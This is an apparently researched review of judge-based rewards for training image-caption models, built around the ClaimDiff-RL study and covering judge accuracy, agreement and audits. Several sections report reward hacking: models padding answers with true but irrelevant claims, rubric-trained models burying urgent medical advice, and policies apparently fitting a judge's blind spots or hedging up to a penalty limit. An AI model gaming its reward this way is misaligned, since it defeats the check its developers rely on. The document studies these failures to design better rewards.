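The last two rows of the table show a flaw in the candidate-only reward. Adding four harmless differences raises it to 0.78, while correcting the chair count raises it only to 0.74. Once the candidate also mentions three chairs, the captions agree on the count, which removes an error but also shortens the list of differences. Adding harmless differences leaves the errors in place but lengthens the list, so the errors make up a smaller share of it.

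Adding a difference can raise a caption's expected reward even when doing so is risky. The café caption has 45% of the highest possible error total, so one more difference raises its expected reward as long as the chance of a major error is below 45%. This threshold would be higher for a worse caption.

Under the relative reward, harmless differences pull the score towards 0.5, which raises the score of a caption that is worse than the reference and lowers the score of a better one. If the candidate adds four true details that the reference lacks, and the judge records each as a medium omission by the reference, the relative reward rises from 0.40 to 0.65, again with the chair count uncorrected. The formula is partly meant to reward true detail, but it also allows enough true detail to outweigh a false statement.

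Rewards based on the share of correct claims have the same weakness, and models learn to exploit it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen3 models for the share of their claims that retrieved documents supported. The models raised their scores partly by adding true but irrelevant information and by replacing details with trivially true statements. The 8-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2.

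The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes the term *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of true claims and *T* is the total number of claims. An answer with eight true claims out of ten scores 0.73 on this term, and adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 0.86. The reward also includes an optional bonus for detail and a check on quality and relevance. But when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the relevance check contributed little, and the reward rose with the number of irrelevant true claims.

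Their trained model didn't clearly exploit this, though. About 36% of its biographies contained such claims, at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers. The model had only about a tenth of the original training, so the result shows that the reward can be raised this way but gives little evidence of how much a fully trained model would exploit it.

### How verdict errors add up

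Suppose the judge gets each verdict right 87% of the time, the accuracy human experts found in the audit for *ClaimDiff-RL*, and that its mistakes are independent. It then gets all four verdicts on a caption right with probability 0.87⁴ ≈ 57%, and all eight with probability 0.87⁸ ≈ 33%.

One wrong charge moves the candidate-only reward by at most 1/8 when there are eight differences, compared with 1/4 when there are four, so this illustration doesn't mean that two thirds of the longer lists produce useless scores. Averaging partly cancels random mistakes, but not mistakes that all go in one direction.

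Real mistakes are neither independent nor balanced. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of the items. The number of mistakes per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if the mistakes had been independent. Such clustering usually leaves more answers with no mistakes and more with several, so the 57% and 33% are probably too low for a judge with the same accuracy.

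Almost all of the judge's mistakes were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which raised the average total by 0.46 points out of ten. Equal leniency towards every answer to a question would cancel out in GRPO. But the mistakes clustered in particular answers more than the difficulty of the checklist items explained, and this extra clustering would change the ranking.

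### Counts, rates and length

False charges penalise long captions if the score is the number of errors charged, but not if it is the share of claims judged wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly faults 5% of correct claims. A flawless caption with 20 claims gets one false charge on average, and a flawless caption with 40 gets two. The longer caption is charged with twice as many errors, but the average error rate is 5% for both.

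*ClaimDiff-RL* uses a rate for training and counts for evaluation. It uses counts because a wordy caption with more false statements should score worse, even if it has few errors per word. A separate count of missing facts keeps very short captions from looking good. Counting also removes the benefit of harmless additions, because they leave the total unchanged. But it penalizes detailed captions more than their real errors justify, and the excess grows with the number of errors the judge wrongly reports.

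The training rate is per difference, so claims on which both captions agree don't count. A caption with 30 claims that agrees with the reference on 28 and is badly wrong on the other two gets a candidate-only reward of 0. Another that differs on ten points and is badly wrong on four gets 0.6, despite having twice as many errors. Dividing by the number of claims in the candidate would avoid this reversal, although padding a caption would still raise its score.

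### Pass or fail

Padding an output can't raise its score if a single error makes the whole output fail. In their own method, Chen and colleagues give a response a reward of 0 if the judge finds any contradiction with the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise. The judge reads the whole response at once instead of splitting it into claims.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for the share-based reward. The two rewards differed more in their effect on answer quality. With this one, the AlpacaEval score fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

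The binary form doesn't explain the whole benefit. Quality still suffered when the researchers made the share-based reward pass-or-fail with a pass mark of 50%. A response with almost no content can also earn the pass-or-fail reward, because it contains nothing to contradict. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy began to write short, uninformative answers.

Pass or fail would be a harsh rule for detailed captions. Correcting only one of the two café errors would not raise the score. If a judge checked 20 correct claims separately and had a 5% chance of wrongly faulting each one, it would fail 64% of flawless captions. If each caption had a 10% chance of passing, all eight captions in a group would fail for 43% of photographs, and those groups would give the policy nothing to learn from.

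### Weighted checklists

A checklist, or rubric, lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is their combined weight divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Unlike *D*, the total weight is the same for every response to the prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Dropout* that such a shared divisor cancels in GRPO, so a response can't gain by enlarging it.

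Some checklists also include faults to avoid. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a response credit for each fault it avoids. If two desired points have weights of 5 and 3 and a fault has a weight of 2, an empty response gets 2/10. Every response starts with this same credit, so it doesn't affect the advantages either.

A weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists. The model's score on checklists of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers four times as long and sometimes buried the urgent advice.

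The researchers then changed only how the judge's decisions were combined. When criteria were grouped and a group earned credit only if the response met every criterion in it, the score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single score, it was 36.7. Partial credit for groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. None of these versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1. An AI judge assigned all of these scores.

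One score for the whole checklist did better than adding up separate decisions. Separate decisions still show where a response fails, but adding them up may be a poor way to compute a reward. One variant merged all the criteria into a single group. In about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses, every response then got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

A sum also ignores how criteria depend on each other. A response could earn a point for the correct dose of a drug that the patient shouldn't take. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes linking the criteria in a graph and calculating the reward from the graph. Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal effects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when a judge scores criteria on a scale, the gap between "met" and "not met" can be wider for some than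 for others. Reducing each score to yes or no gives every criterion the same gap but creates many ties.

A simpler safeguard is to give important and unimportant content fixed shares of the score. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this in GAMUT, a benchmark of factual completeness. Critical facts make up 60% of the score, valuable ones 30% and background 10%, however many checks each category has. On a question with all three kinds, twenty correct background details can add no more than 0.1 to the score.

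GAMUT also separates omissions from false statements more sharply than *ClaimDiff-RL*, which penalizes a false statement only 1.28 times as much as an omission. Within each category, a met check scores 1, a partly met one 0.5, a missing one 0 and a contradicted one −2, and a contradiction counts as two checks in the divisor. For example, if a response meets one of two critical checks, its critical score is 0.5 when the other fact is missing and −0.33 when the response contradicts it.

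## How accurate the verdicts are and how that is measured

The 87% accuracy in the calculation above is the share of Gemini's labels that three experts upheld in the human audit in *ClaimDiff-RL*. They checked about 300 labels for hallucinations and missing facts, from about 100 samples, against the photographs and human captions.

The margin of error could be as wide as 7 percentage points either way. It would be about 4 points if the 300 labels were independent, but there were about three labels per sample, and Zhu found that a judge's mistakes tend to cluster in particular outputs.

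It would be easy to read the result as "the judge finds 87% of the errors", but the experts seem to have checked mainly errors that the judge had reported. Three labels per sample is close to the number of errors it reports per caption (2.3 for one of the trained models), whereas a long caption makes dozens of claims. If so, the 87% is a measure of precision. Suppose all 300 labels were reported errors, of which 261 were real:

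| Real errors in the captions | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 261 | 29 | 90% |
| 435 | 261 | 174 | 60% |
| 870 | 261 | 609 | 30% |

The audit would produce 87% in every row. It provides a good deal of information about false charges but very little about missed errors, which are probably the bigger problem because omissions are so hard to notice.

The experts also saw Gemini's label before deciding, which makes it easier to agree with the label, and the paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another. People often disagree about errors. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, human graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether a solution contained incorrect logic. Counting chairs is easier than checking logic, but a few of the 13% of labels that the experts rejected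 may have been right.

The audit covers only the evaluation prompt. The reward prompt has different verdicts and different rules for omissions, and nobody has published an audit of it.

### Agreement between two judges

*ClaimDiff-RL* also compares Gemini 3 Pro Preview with GPT-5.2 as judges. Both counted the errors in captions that three models wrote for the 160 test images, giving 480 pairs of counts. The table shows the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both judges rank the captions in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

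| Captions written by | Hallucinations, with reference | Hallucinations, without | Missing facts, with reference | Missing facts, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.419 | 0.372 | 0.302 |
| Model trained with the relative reward | 0.452 | 0.321 | 0.270 | 0.192 |
| Model trained with the candidate-only reward | 0.459 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.166 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.377 | 0.334 | 0.284 |

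These are correlations between counts, so they don't show whether the judges found the same errors. The correlation would be perfect even if one judge always reported twice as many errors as the other.

In every row, the judges agree less on missing facts than on hallucinations, so the omission counts depend more on the choice of judge. A correlation of 0.334 is weak support for ranking individual captions by what they leave out, though averages over 160 images are steadier.

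The drop in correlation after training, from 0.651 to about 0.45 for hallucinations, has at least three possible explanations. *ClaimDiff-RL* proposes that training removed the obvious errors and left subtler ones, on which judges differ more. A more worrying possibility is that training fitted the captions to Gemini, which supplied the rewards. It would then have removed the errors that Gemini detects and left those it misses, including some that GPT-5.2 detects. Third, the drop may be purely statistical. If most captions now have one or two errors rather than anywhere from zero to six, the error counts vary less, which lowers the correlation even if both judges are as accurate as before.

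The published correlations fit all three explanations. Telling them apart would require human error lists for captions from before and after training. If the remaining errors are just subtler, both judges' recall should fall by similar amounts. If the captions are fitted to Gemini, its recall should fall further than GPT-5.2's, and people should confirm a growing number of errors that only GPT-5.2 reported. A second training run with GPT-5.2 as the judge would also test for this fitting, because the asymmetry should then reverse. Researchers could check the statistical explanation by comparing the judges on sets of captions with the same spread of human-counted errors.

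### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Perfect agreement between Gemini and GPT-5.2 wouldn't prove that either is right, since they may make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models do this. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people.

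For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information, where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

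The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would all have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

Using models from different companies didn't help much. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from two companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.603). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, older models related to the two judges in *ClaimDiff-RL*, had a correlation of 0.52, so together they are about as informative as 1.3 independent judges.

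Some of these "errors" are defensible minority readings, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.67 judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label. It was also worth close to two judges on a benchmark of preferences between chatbot answers. Neither task involves checking claims against a photograph, and the models are now old, so the exact figure may not apply to caption judges.

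Judges can also agree because they all take the same side of a real dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models.

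The models agreed with each other more than the examiners did because of five of the fifteen answers. On the other ten, agreement was the same within both groups (0.75), so the models weren't better at applying the rules. The five answers were all to one question, where the official rules don't specify how to grade a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the higher range and none consistently used the lower one. Fifteen answers is a small sample, but it shows how a panel of models can look more reliable than the experts because it represents only one of the experts' opinions.

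### Comparing a judge's errors with a human list

To measure false charges and missed errors together, researchers need a list of the real errors that people have compiled independently of the judge being tested. They can then match it against the judge's list, counting items found only on the judge's list as false charges and items found only on the human list as missed errors.

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces VC-RewardBench, a test of how well judges find differences between images. Its 1,335 image pairs cover 595 charts, 442 vector graphics and 298 tables. Each pair has an original and a flawed copy, rendered from a model's attempt to reproduce the original as code or text. The judge must list the discrepancies and rate the severity of each. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) drafted the correct lists, and reviewers with doctoral-level training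 merged and filtered them. The lists contain about 2.6 errors per pair.

Two descriptions of the same error rarely use the same words, so another language model does the matching. It applies a strict standard and a lenient one that tolerates partial matches. The scores are F1, in per cent:

| Judge | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | Correlation of total severity with the correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
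| Visual-ERM (8 billion parameters, trained for this task) | 42.1 | 44.7 | 0.584 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 43.4 | 0.534 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8 | 40.9 | 0.591 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 35.0 | 0.589 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 29.5 | 32.4 | 0.562 |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 29.5 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.3 | 6.5 | 0.175 |

These are the published scores from March 2026, and newer models probably do better.

Testing only a judge's total scores isn't enough, as the last column shows. GPT-4o's totals tracked the correct ones slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash's did, even though GPT-4o was much worse at identifying the errors. Proof grading has a similar problem. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's marks correlated highly with experts' marks on 840 solutions. Yet the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on correct but unconventional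 proofs.

Liu and colleagues report only F1, not precision and recall separately. A strict F1 of 42 could mean that 80% of the errors the judge reports are real and it finds 28% of all errors, or that 28% are real and it finds 80%. The difference matters when the judge's verdicts are used as a reward, because the first judge would miss most errors and the second would penalize captions for many errors they don't contain.

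The choice of matching model makes little difference. Visual-ERM's strict score ranged from 40.8 to 43.0 across four matchers. How the correct lists were made is a bigger concern. If all three drafting models overlooked an error, the correct list may not include it, and a judge that finds it would be penalized for a false positive. GPT-5-mini also labelled Visual-ERM's training data, helped to draft the test's lists, and appears to have done the matching for the headline scores. Visual-ERM's lead of 1.5 points over Gemini 3 Flash is therefore not strong evidence that it is the better judge.

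The task also differs from grading captions because the original image is correct by definition, so every discrepancy is an error in the copy. VC-RewardBench tests how well a judge lists differences, but not whether the judge would reject a false reference.

*VCap* (2026), a study of rewards for captioning, has an evaluation much closer to the café example. Five models each captioned the same 500 images. A judge compared every caption with each of the other four for that image and listed the missing and inconsistent facts. A program then removed obvious mistakes from the list, and people decided whether each remaining item was a real error. With four references, an error is more likely to show up in at least one comparison. But people saw only the items left on the list, so this evaluation can't count the errors that all the comparisons missed.

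### The same test for proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read 888 proofs written by models and marked the first *fatal* error, which breaks the whole argument, and every earlier *recoverable* error, such as a slip in notation. The judge sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution, and has to report the errors it finds.

An error reported by the judge counts as correct only if the judge names the right step, gives essentially the same reason as the expert, and is supported by the text of the proof. Otherwise it counts as a false positive. An error the expert found counts as missed if the judge omits it, places it in the wrong step or gives the wrong reason. The reason has to match because a judge can pick the right step by luck. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also requires the right reason in its test of proof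 graders, which uses referees' reports.

The table gives false rejections and false acceptances, followed by a mark for how well the judge explained what was wrong with the invalid proofs:

| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Mark on invalid proofs (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8 |
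| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0 |

The last column includes partial credit. For an invalid proof, a judge earns full marks for finding every relevant error, 75% for finding the fatal error but missing others, 50% for rejecting the proof for the wrong reason, and nothing for accepting it. Dividing the mark by the share of invalid proofs rejected gives a rough measure of how good the judge's reasons for rejection are. This is about 75% for GPT-5.5 and about 92% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude accepted far more invalid proofs, but its reasons for rejecting the others were usually right.

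GPT-5.5's wrong rejections and wrong acceptances had different causes. It rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about a step that mathematicians conventionally leave out. It accepted 112 invalid proofs, two thirds of which contained faulty reasoning. Neither a single accuracy figure nor an audit limited to reported errors would show this difference.

Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts, so the set is harder than average and these rates aren't estimates for ordinary proofs. The scoring prompt also treats a proof with only recoverable errors as incorrect, so some of the false acceptances may involve no more than a slip in notation. The design will stay useful longer than the scores, which come from models that predate the autumn of 2026. A caption benchmark built the same way, with experts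 marking every error in a full caption, would answer the question that the 87% leaves open.

### Running the same judge twice

Judging the same claims twice gives a lower limit on the error rate without human labels. If a claim has one right verdict and two runs give different ones, at least one run is wrong. In Xu's test with two hosting services, gpt-oss-120b gave different verdicts on 62 of 279 claims, so at least 62 of its 558 verdicts (11%) were wrong, regardless of the dataset's labels.

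The reverse doesn't hold, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Kong and colleagues provide a good illustration. They trained a grader on expert annotations, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 held-out proofs, compared with the grader without this rule:

| | Without the rule | All eight runs must accept | If the runs were independent |
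|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | 85.0% | nearly 100% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that the eight runs are independent. For valid proofs, for example, it is 0.814 to the eighth power. The actual results were close to the first column, so the runs mostly gave the same verdict, whether right or wrong. The rule therefore added few false rejections, but all eight runs still accepted 15% of the invalid proofs. More runs of the same judge would probably not have caught many of them.

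*ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't report how often its judge reaches the same findings when run again on the same input. Its evaluation uses deterministic decoding, where the model always chooses the most probable next word. This makes the results more reproducible but doesn't show which verdicts were close. A better check would run the judge several times with some randomness and record which errors recur. It should track the list and the verdicts separately, since an error can disappear either because the judge didn't list the difference or because it gave it a different verdict.

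### Correcting totals with a human-labelled sample

If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can correct an average score. Suppose a judge passes a share *q* of a model's proofs. It accepts a share *t* of the valid ones and a share *f* of the invalid ones. If *p* is the true share of valid proofs, then *q* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and therefore:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

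Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Claude Opus 4.8's rates in the table are *t* = 0.964 and *f* = 0.621. If it passes 80% of a new model's proofs, the corrected share of valid proofs is (0.80 − 0.621)/(0.964 − 0.621) ≈ 0.52.

The correction is only as accurate as the two rates it uses. If *f* were 0.57, the answer would be 58%, and if it were 0.67, 44%. To estimate *f* within 5 points, researchers would need about 360 human-labeled invalid proofs from the model they want to grade. The rates above come from unusually hard proofs and could be badly wrong for a different set.

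Error counts in captions allow a simpler correction. Gemini found 1.52 hallucinations per caption in one trained model's output. If people checked a random 40 of those captions and found 0.4 more real hallucinations per caption than Gemini had, the corrected average would be 1.92. This corrects for both the errors Gemini wrongly reported and the ones it missed, as long as the people don't start from Gemini's list. With only 40 captions, though, the correction could be imprecise. If the gap between the human count and Gemini's had a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error would be about 0.5 either way, enough to hide a difference of 0.3 between two models.

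Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A hundred labelled captions plus any number of judged ones would then be worth at most two hundred labelled captions. A much stronger judge could save more labelling, but developers of the most capable models don't have one.

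Such corrections make averages more accurate but don't identify which captions the judge got wrong, so they can't correct the individual rewards of the eight captions in a GRPO group. Each model also needs its own labelled sample, because a judge that misses 30% of one model's errors may miss 50% of another's.

### What an adequate audit would include

An audit of the caption judge should start with people who haven't seen the judge's output. Two of them would each check the same random set of captions against the photographs, claim by claim, and note what each caption should have mentioned. A third person would settle disagreements and could mark a claim as undecidable. After that, the auditors would look at the errors that only the judge reported, since some of these will be real.

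Two independent lists also help estimate how many errors both people missed. If one person finds 60 real errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50/40 = 75. Together the lists contain 70, so about five are missing. The true total is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same inconspicuous details.

The auditors can test for specific weaknesses by planting errors. They would take a caption they had verified and change one detail, such as the number of chairs, or delete one, such as the menu. The judge would grade both versions, so the test would show false errors it reports as well as real ones it misses. For each miss, the auditors should record whether the judge never listed the difference or listed it and then gave the wrong verdict, because the remedies differ. They should also plant the same false detail in the candidate and the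 reference to measure how often the judge catches a mistake that comparing the two captions can't reveal.

Planted errors can't replace real ones, because a judge's recall on planted errors is likely to be too high. The omissions Fox and colleagues planted in clinical notes stood out more than those in real notes. Planted errors are most useful for comparing two prompts or two judges, or for finding which kinds of error a judge misses.

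The audit should use the exact prompt that produces the rewards and cover captions from before, during and after training, since a judge's accuracy can change as the policy changes. It should report wrongly flagged errors and missed errors separately for contradictions, extra information and missing facts. The judge should evaluate a subset of the captions several times.

To measure a recall of about 70% to within 5 points, the auditors need roughly 320 real errors. At three errors per caption, that is about 110 captions for each stage of training, or somewhat more if errors cluster. The audit in *ClaimDiff-RL* already covered about 100 samples. The extra work is in reading each caption in full and searching the photograph for what it leaves out, which takes far longer than approving or rejecting three labels.

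## The image-caption experiment

*ClaimDiff-RL*, published in May 2026, tests difference-based grading by using it to train caption models. It compares four rewards: a whole-output score from a judge given a reference caption, a whole-output score from a judge without one, the candidate-only reward and the relative reward.

### One starting point, four rewards

The policy started as Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters that accepts images and text. The researchers first fine-tuned it to imitate captions by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They then trained four separate copies, one with each reward, using the same training settings and the same 10,000 images from the fine-tuning pool. For each image, the policy wrote eight captions in response to the request "Please describe this image in detail."

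Training didn't change the image encoder, so it could change how the policy used the encoder's output but not what information the encoder extracted from the photograph.

The judge scored each whole output with an integer from 0 to 10. Its instructions were to consider accuracy, coverage and clarity, to penalise hallucinations more than omissions, and not to reward length by itself.

These runs lack the list of differences, but they also score captions differently from the difference-based runs. Their 11-point scale probably produces more ties among eight captions than the two formulas do. The formulas also penalize a false statement 1.28 times as much as an omission, whereas here the ratio is left to the judge. If Gemini used a much higher ratio, that alone would make the policy more cautious. A fifth run, in which the judge listed the differences and then chose its own overall score, could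 have separated the effect of the list from the effects of the scoring method.

### The 160-image test

The main test uses 160 images from public benchmarks, each with a caption written by a person. The researchers fixed the set before evaluating any model and balanced the kinds of image in it. Gemini compares each model's caption with the human one and counts hallucinations and missing facts, but it doesn't check the missing facts against the image. The scores are the average number of each per caption.

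All the models receive the same captioning prompt, which is much more detailed than the training request. It specifies a length of 200 to 300 words and lists things to cover, such as lighting and camera angle. A model that learned to write short captions in training may therefore write longer ones in the test, so the test may understate how much detail its captions lost.

With only 160 images, small differences between models could be due to chance. If hallucinations per caption follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models is about ±0.27. For missing facts, with a mean of 0.8, it is about ±0.20. The real margins could be narrower because the models describe the same images, or wider because two training runs with the same reward can produce different results.

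### Fewer hallucinations, but less detail

Both whole-output scores reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. A caption that mentions only "outdoor seating", for example, can't get the number of chairs wrong. The relative reward produced the longest captions and kept the number of missing facts low. The candidate-only reward reduced hallucinations further than the relative reward, without a large increase in missing facts.

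One likely reason is that judges notice false statements more easily than omissions, as in the clinical-notes study by Fox and colleagues. If the caption judge has the same weakness, deleting a doubtful claim removes a likely penalty and rarely adds another. The whole-output prompts called for good coverage, but that instruction wouldn't help much if the judge couldn't recognize poor coverage.

A separate benchmark, CAPability, confirms the loss of detail (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025, *What Is a Good Caption?*). It contains about 1,000 images or videos for each of several aspects of a caption, such as counting or colour. Each one is annotated with a single fact that people have checked, such as the number of chairs. GPT-4 Turbo judges whether a caption gets that fact right, gets it wrong or doesn't mention it. Precision is the share of captions mentioning the fact that get it right, and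 recall is the share of all captions that get it right.

The table shows the F1 scores for still images, along with average scores on five tests in which the models answer questions about images:

| Model | Caption F1, average | Counting | Spatial relations | Image questions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 69.0 | 43.5 | 58.9 | 66.90 |
| After caption fine-tuning | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 58.23 |
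| + whole-output score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 61.32 |
| + whole-output score, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 60.08 |
| + relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 63.53 |
| + candidate-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 60.69 |
| Candidate-only, without caption fine-tuning | – | – | – | 67.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 75.7 | 48.5 | 62.8 | – |

The average covers nine aspects and roughly 9,000 images, so chance differences between two models should usually be below about 1.5 points. The relative reward's gain of 2.0 points is therefore probably real, while the candidate-only reward made no clear difference. Counting and spatial relations account for about two thirds of the relative reward's net gain.

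The model trained with the relative reward also scored higher than Gemini on counting, spatial relations and scene recognition. *ClaimDiff-RL* highlights this result, but the leads are only 0.8 to 1.4 points, and chance could easily produce differences that small in tests of about 1,000 images each. Gemini's average is 4.2 points higher, mostly because it is much better at naming characters (69.2 against 43.1).

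CAPability is a weak test of hallucination because it checks only one fact per image. A caption can invent a bicycle and a cat and still get full marks for counting the chairs correctly. Longer captions also have an advantage because they are more likely to mention that fact. So the scores support the finding that whole-output rewards led to a loss of detail, but they provide little evidence of which model hallucinated least.

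### Answering questions about images

Learning to imitate long captions apparently damaged other visual skills. Fine-tuning on Gemini's captions, which came before reinforcement learning, lowered the average score on image questions (last column) from 66.90 to 58.23. The score fell most on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, from 74.5 to 53.5.

Training with the relative reward recovered about 60% of the average loss. Every other reward also recovered some of it, and the whole-output score with a reference did slightly better than the candidate-only reward. Reinforcement learning on the model's own captions may have helped regardless of which reward was used.

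The best result came from skipping the fine-tuning. Training the original Qwen model with the candidate-only reward raised its average slightly, from 66.90 to 67.52. The researchers don't give caption F1 scores for this version, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning improved the final captions enough to justify the damage.

### Changing the weights and the hedging penalty

The researchers also trained models with three sets of severity weights, using the relative reward without the hedging penalty:

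| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | Hallucinations | Missing facts | Errors beyond those in Gemini's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 (default) | 1.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The first two counts come from the 160-image test. The last column uses 3,000 other images, for which Gemini wrote the reference captions. This column shows the average number of errors the judge finds in the policy's caption minus the number it finds in the reference. All three values are positive, so by Gemini's own count the policy still made more errors than Gemini did.

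The default weights produced 0.58 fewer hallucinations and 0.27 more missing facts per caption than equal weights. Both differences are larger than the rough margins of error. This is good evidence that the weights can change the balance between false statements and omissions, at least as Gemini counts them.

The step to the strongest weights is less convincing. It removed another 0.28 hallucinations and added 0.16 missing facts, but both changes are close to or within the margins. It also changed the penalty for omissions only slightly.

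The best setting depends on the measure. The strongest weights do best when the two counts from the 160-image test are added together (2.24 errors, against 2.36 for the default), but the default does best in the comparison with Gemini's captions. It also depends on what the captions are for. Someone searching a photo archive may prefer more detail, while a blind user who can't check the photograph may prefer fewer false statements.

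The hedging penalty had a clearer effect. Without it, the policy used 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words instead of 0.89, or roughly four in a 250-word caption instead of two. Hallucinations fell only from 1.60 to 1.52 and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80, so the penalty seems to have had little effect on either count.

The lower rate is close to one hedge per 90 words, the most the policy could use without a penalty. The policy may have learned to hedge up to that limit. Training with a different limit would test this, because the hedging rate should then change to match it.

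### One model in several roles

Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the captions for fine-tuning, wrote the references, gave all four kinds of reward and graded the 160-image test. A drop in the number of errors that Gemini reports could therefore partly reflect captions fitted to its blind spots. The results depend on Gemini to different degrees:

| Result | What the captions or answers are compared with | Who or what does the scoring |
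|---|---|---|
| Errors beyond those in Gemini's captions | images and Gemini's captions | Gemini |
| Hallucinations and missing facts | images and human captions | Gemini |
| Caption F1 | annotations checked by people | GPT-4 Turbo, in the benchmark's standard method |
| Image questions | the benchmarks' answers | the benchmarks' scoring methods |
| Hedging and caption length | nothing | a program that counts words or phrases |

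Gemini also gave the whole-output scores, so this could have affected all four runs, though perhaps not equally. The test resembles the difference-based rewards more than the whole-output ones, because the judge in the test also compares two captions and lists where they differ. A policy that had adapted to that procedure could have an advantage in the test.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 doesn't remove this concern, because it leaves out the models trained on whole-output scores. It also gives only correlations, not the average number of errors GPT-5.2 found for each model. Those averages would show whether a second judge ranks the models in the same order, and GPT-5.2 has already counted the errors for three of the models.

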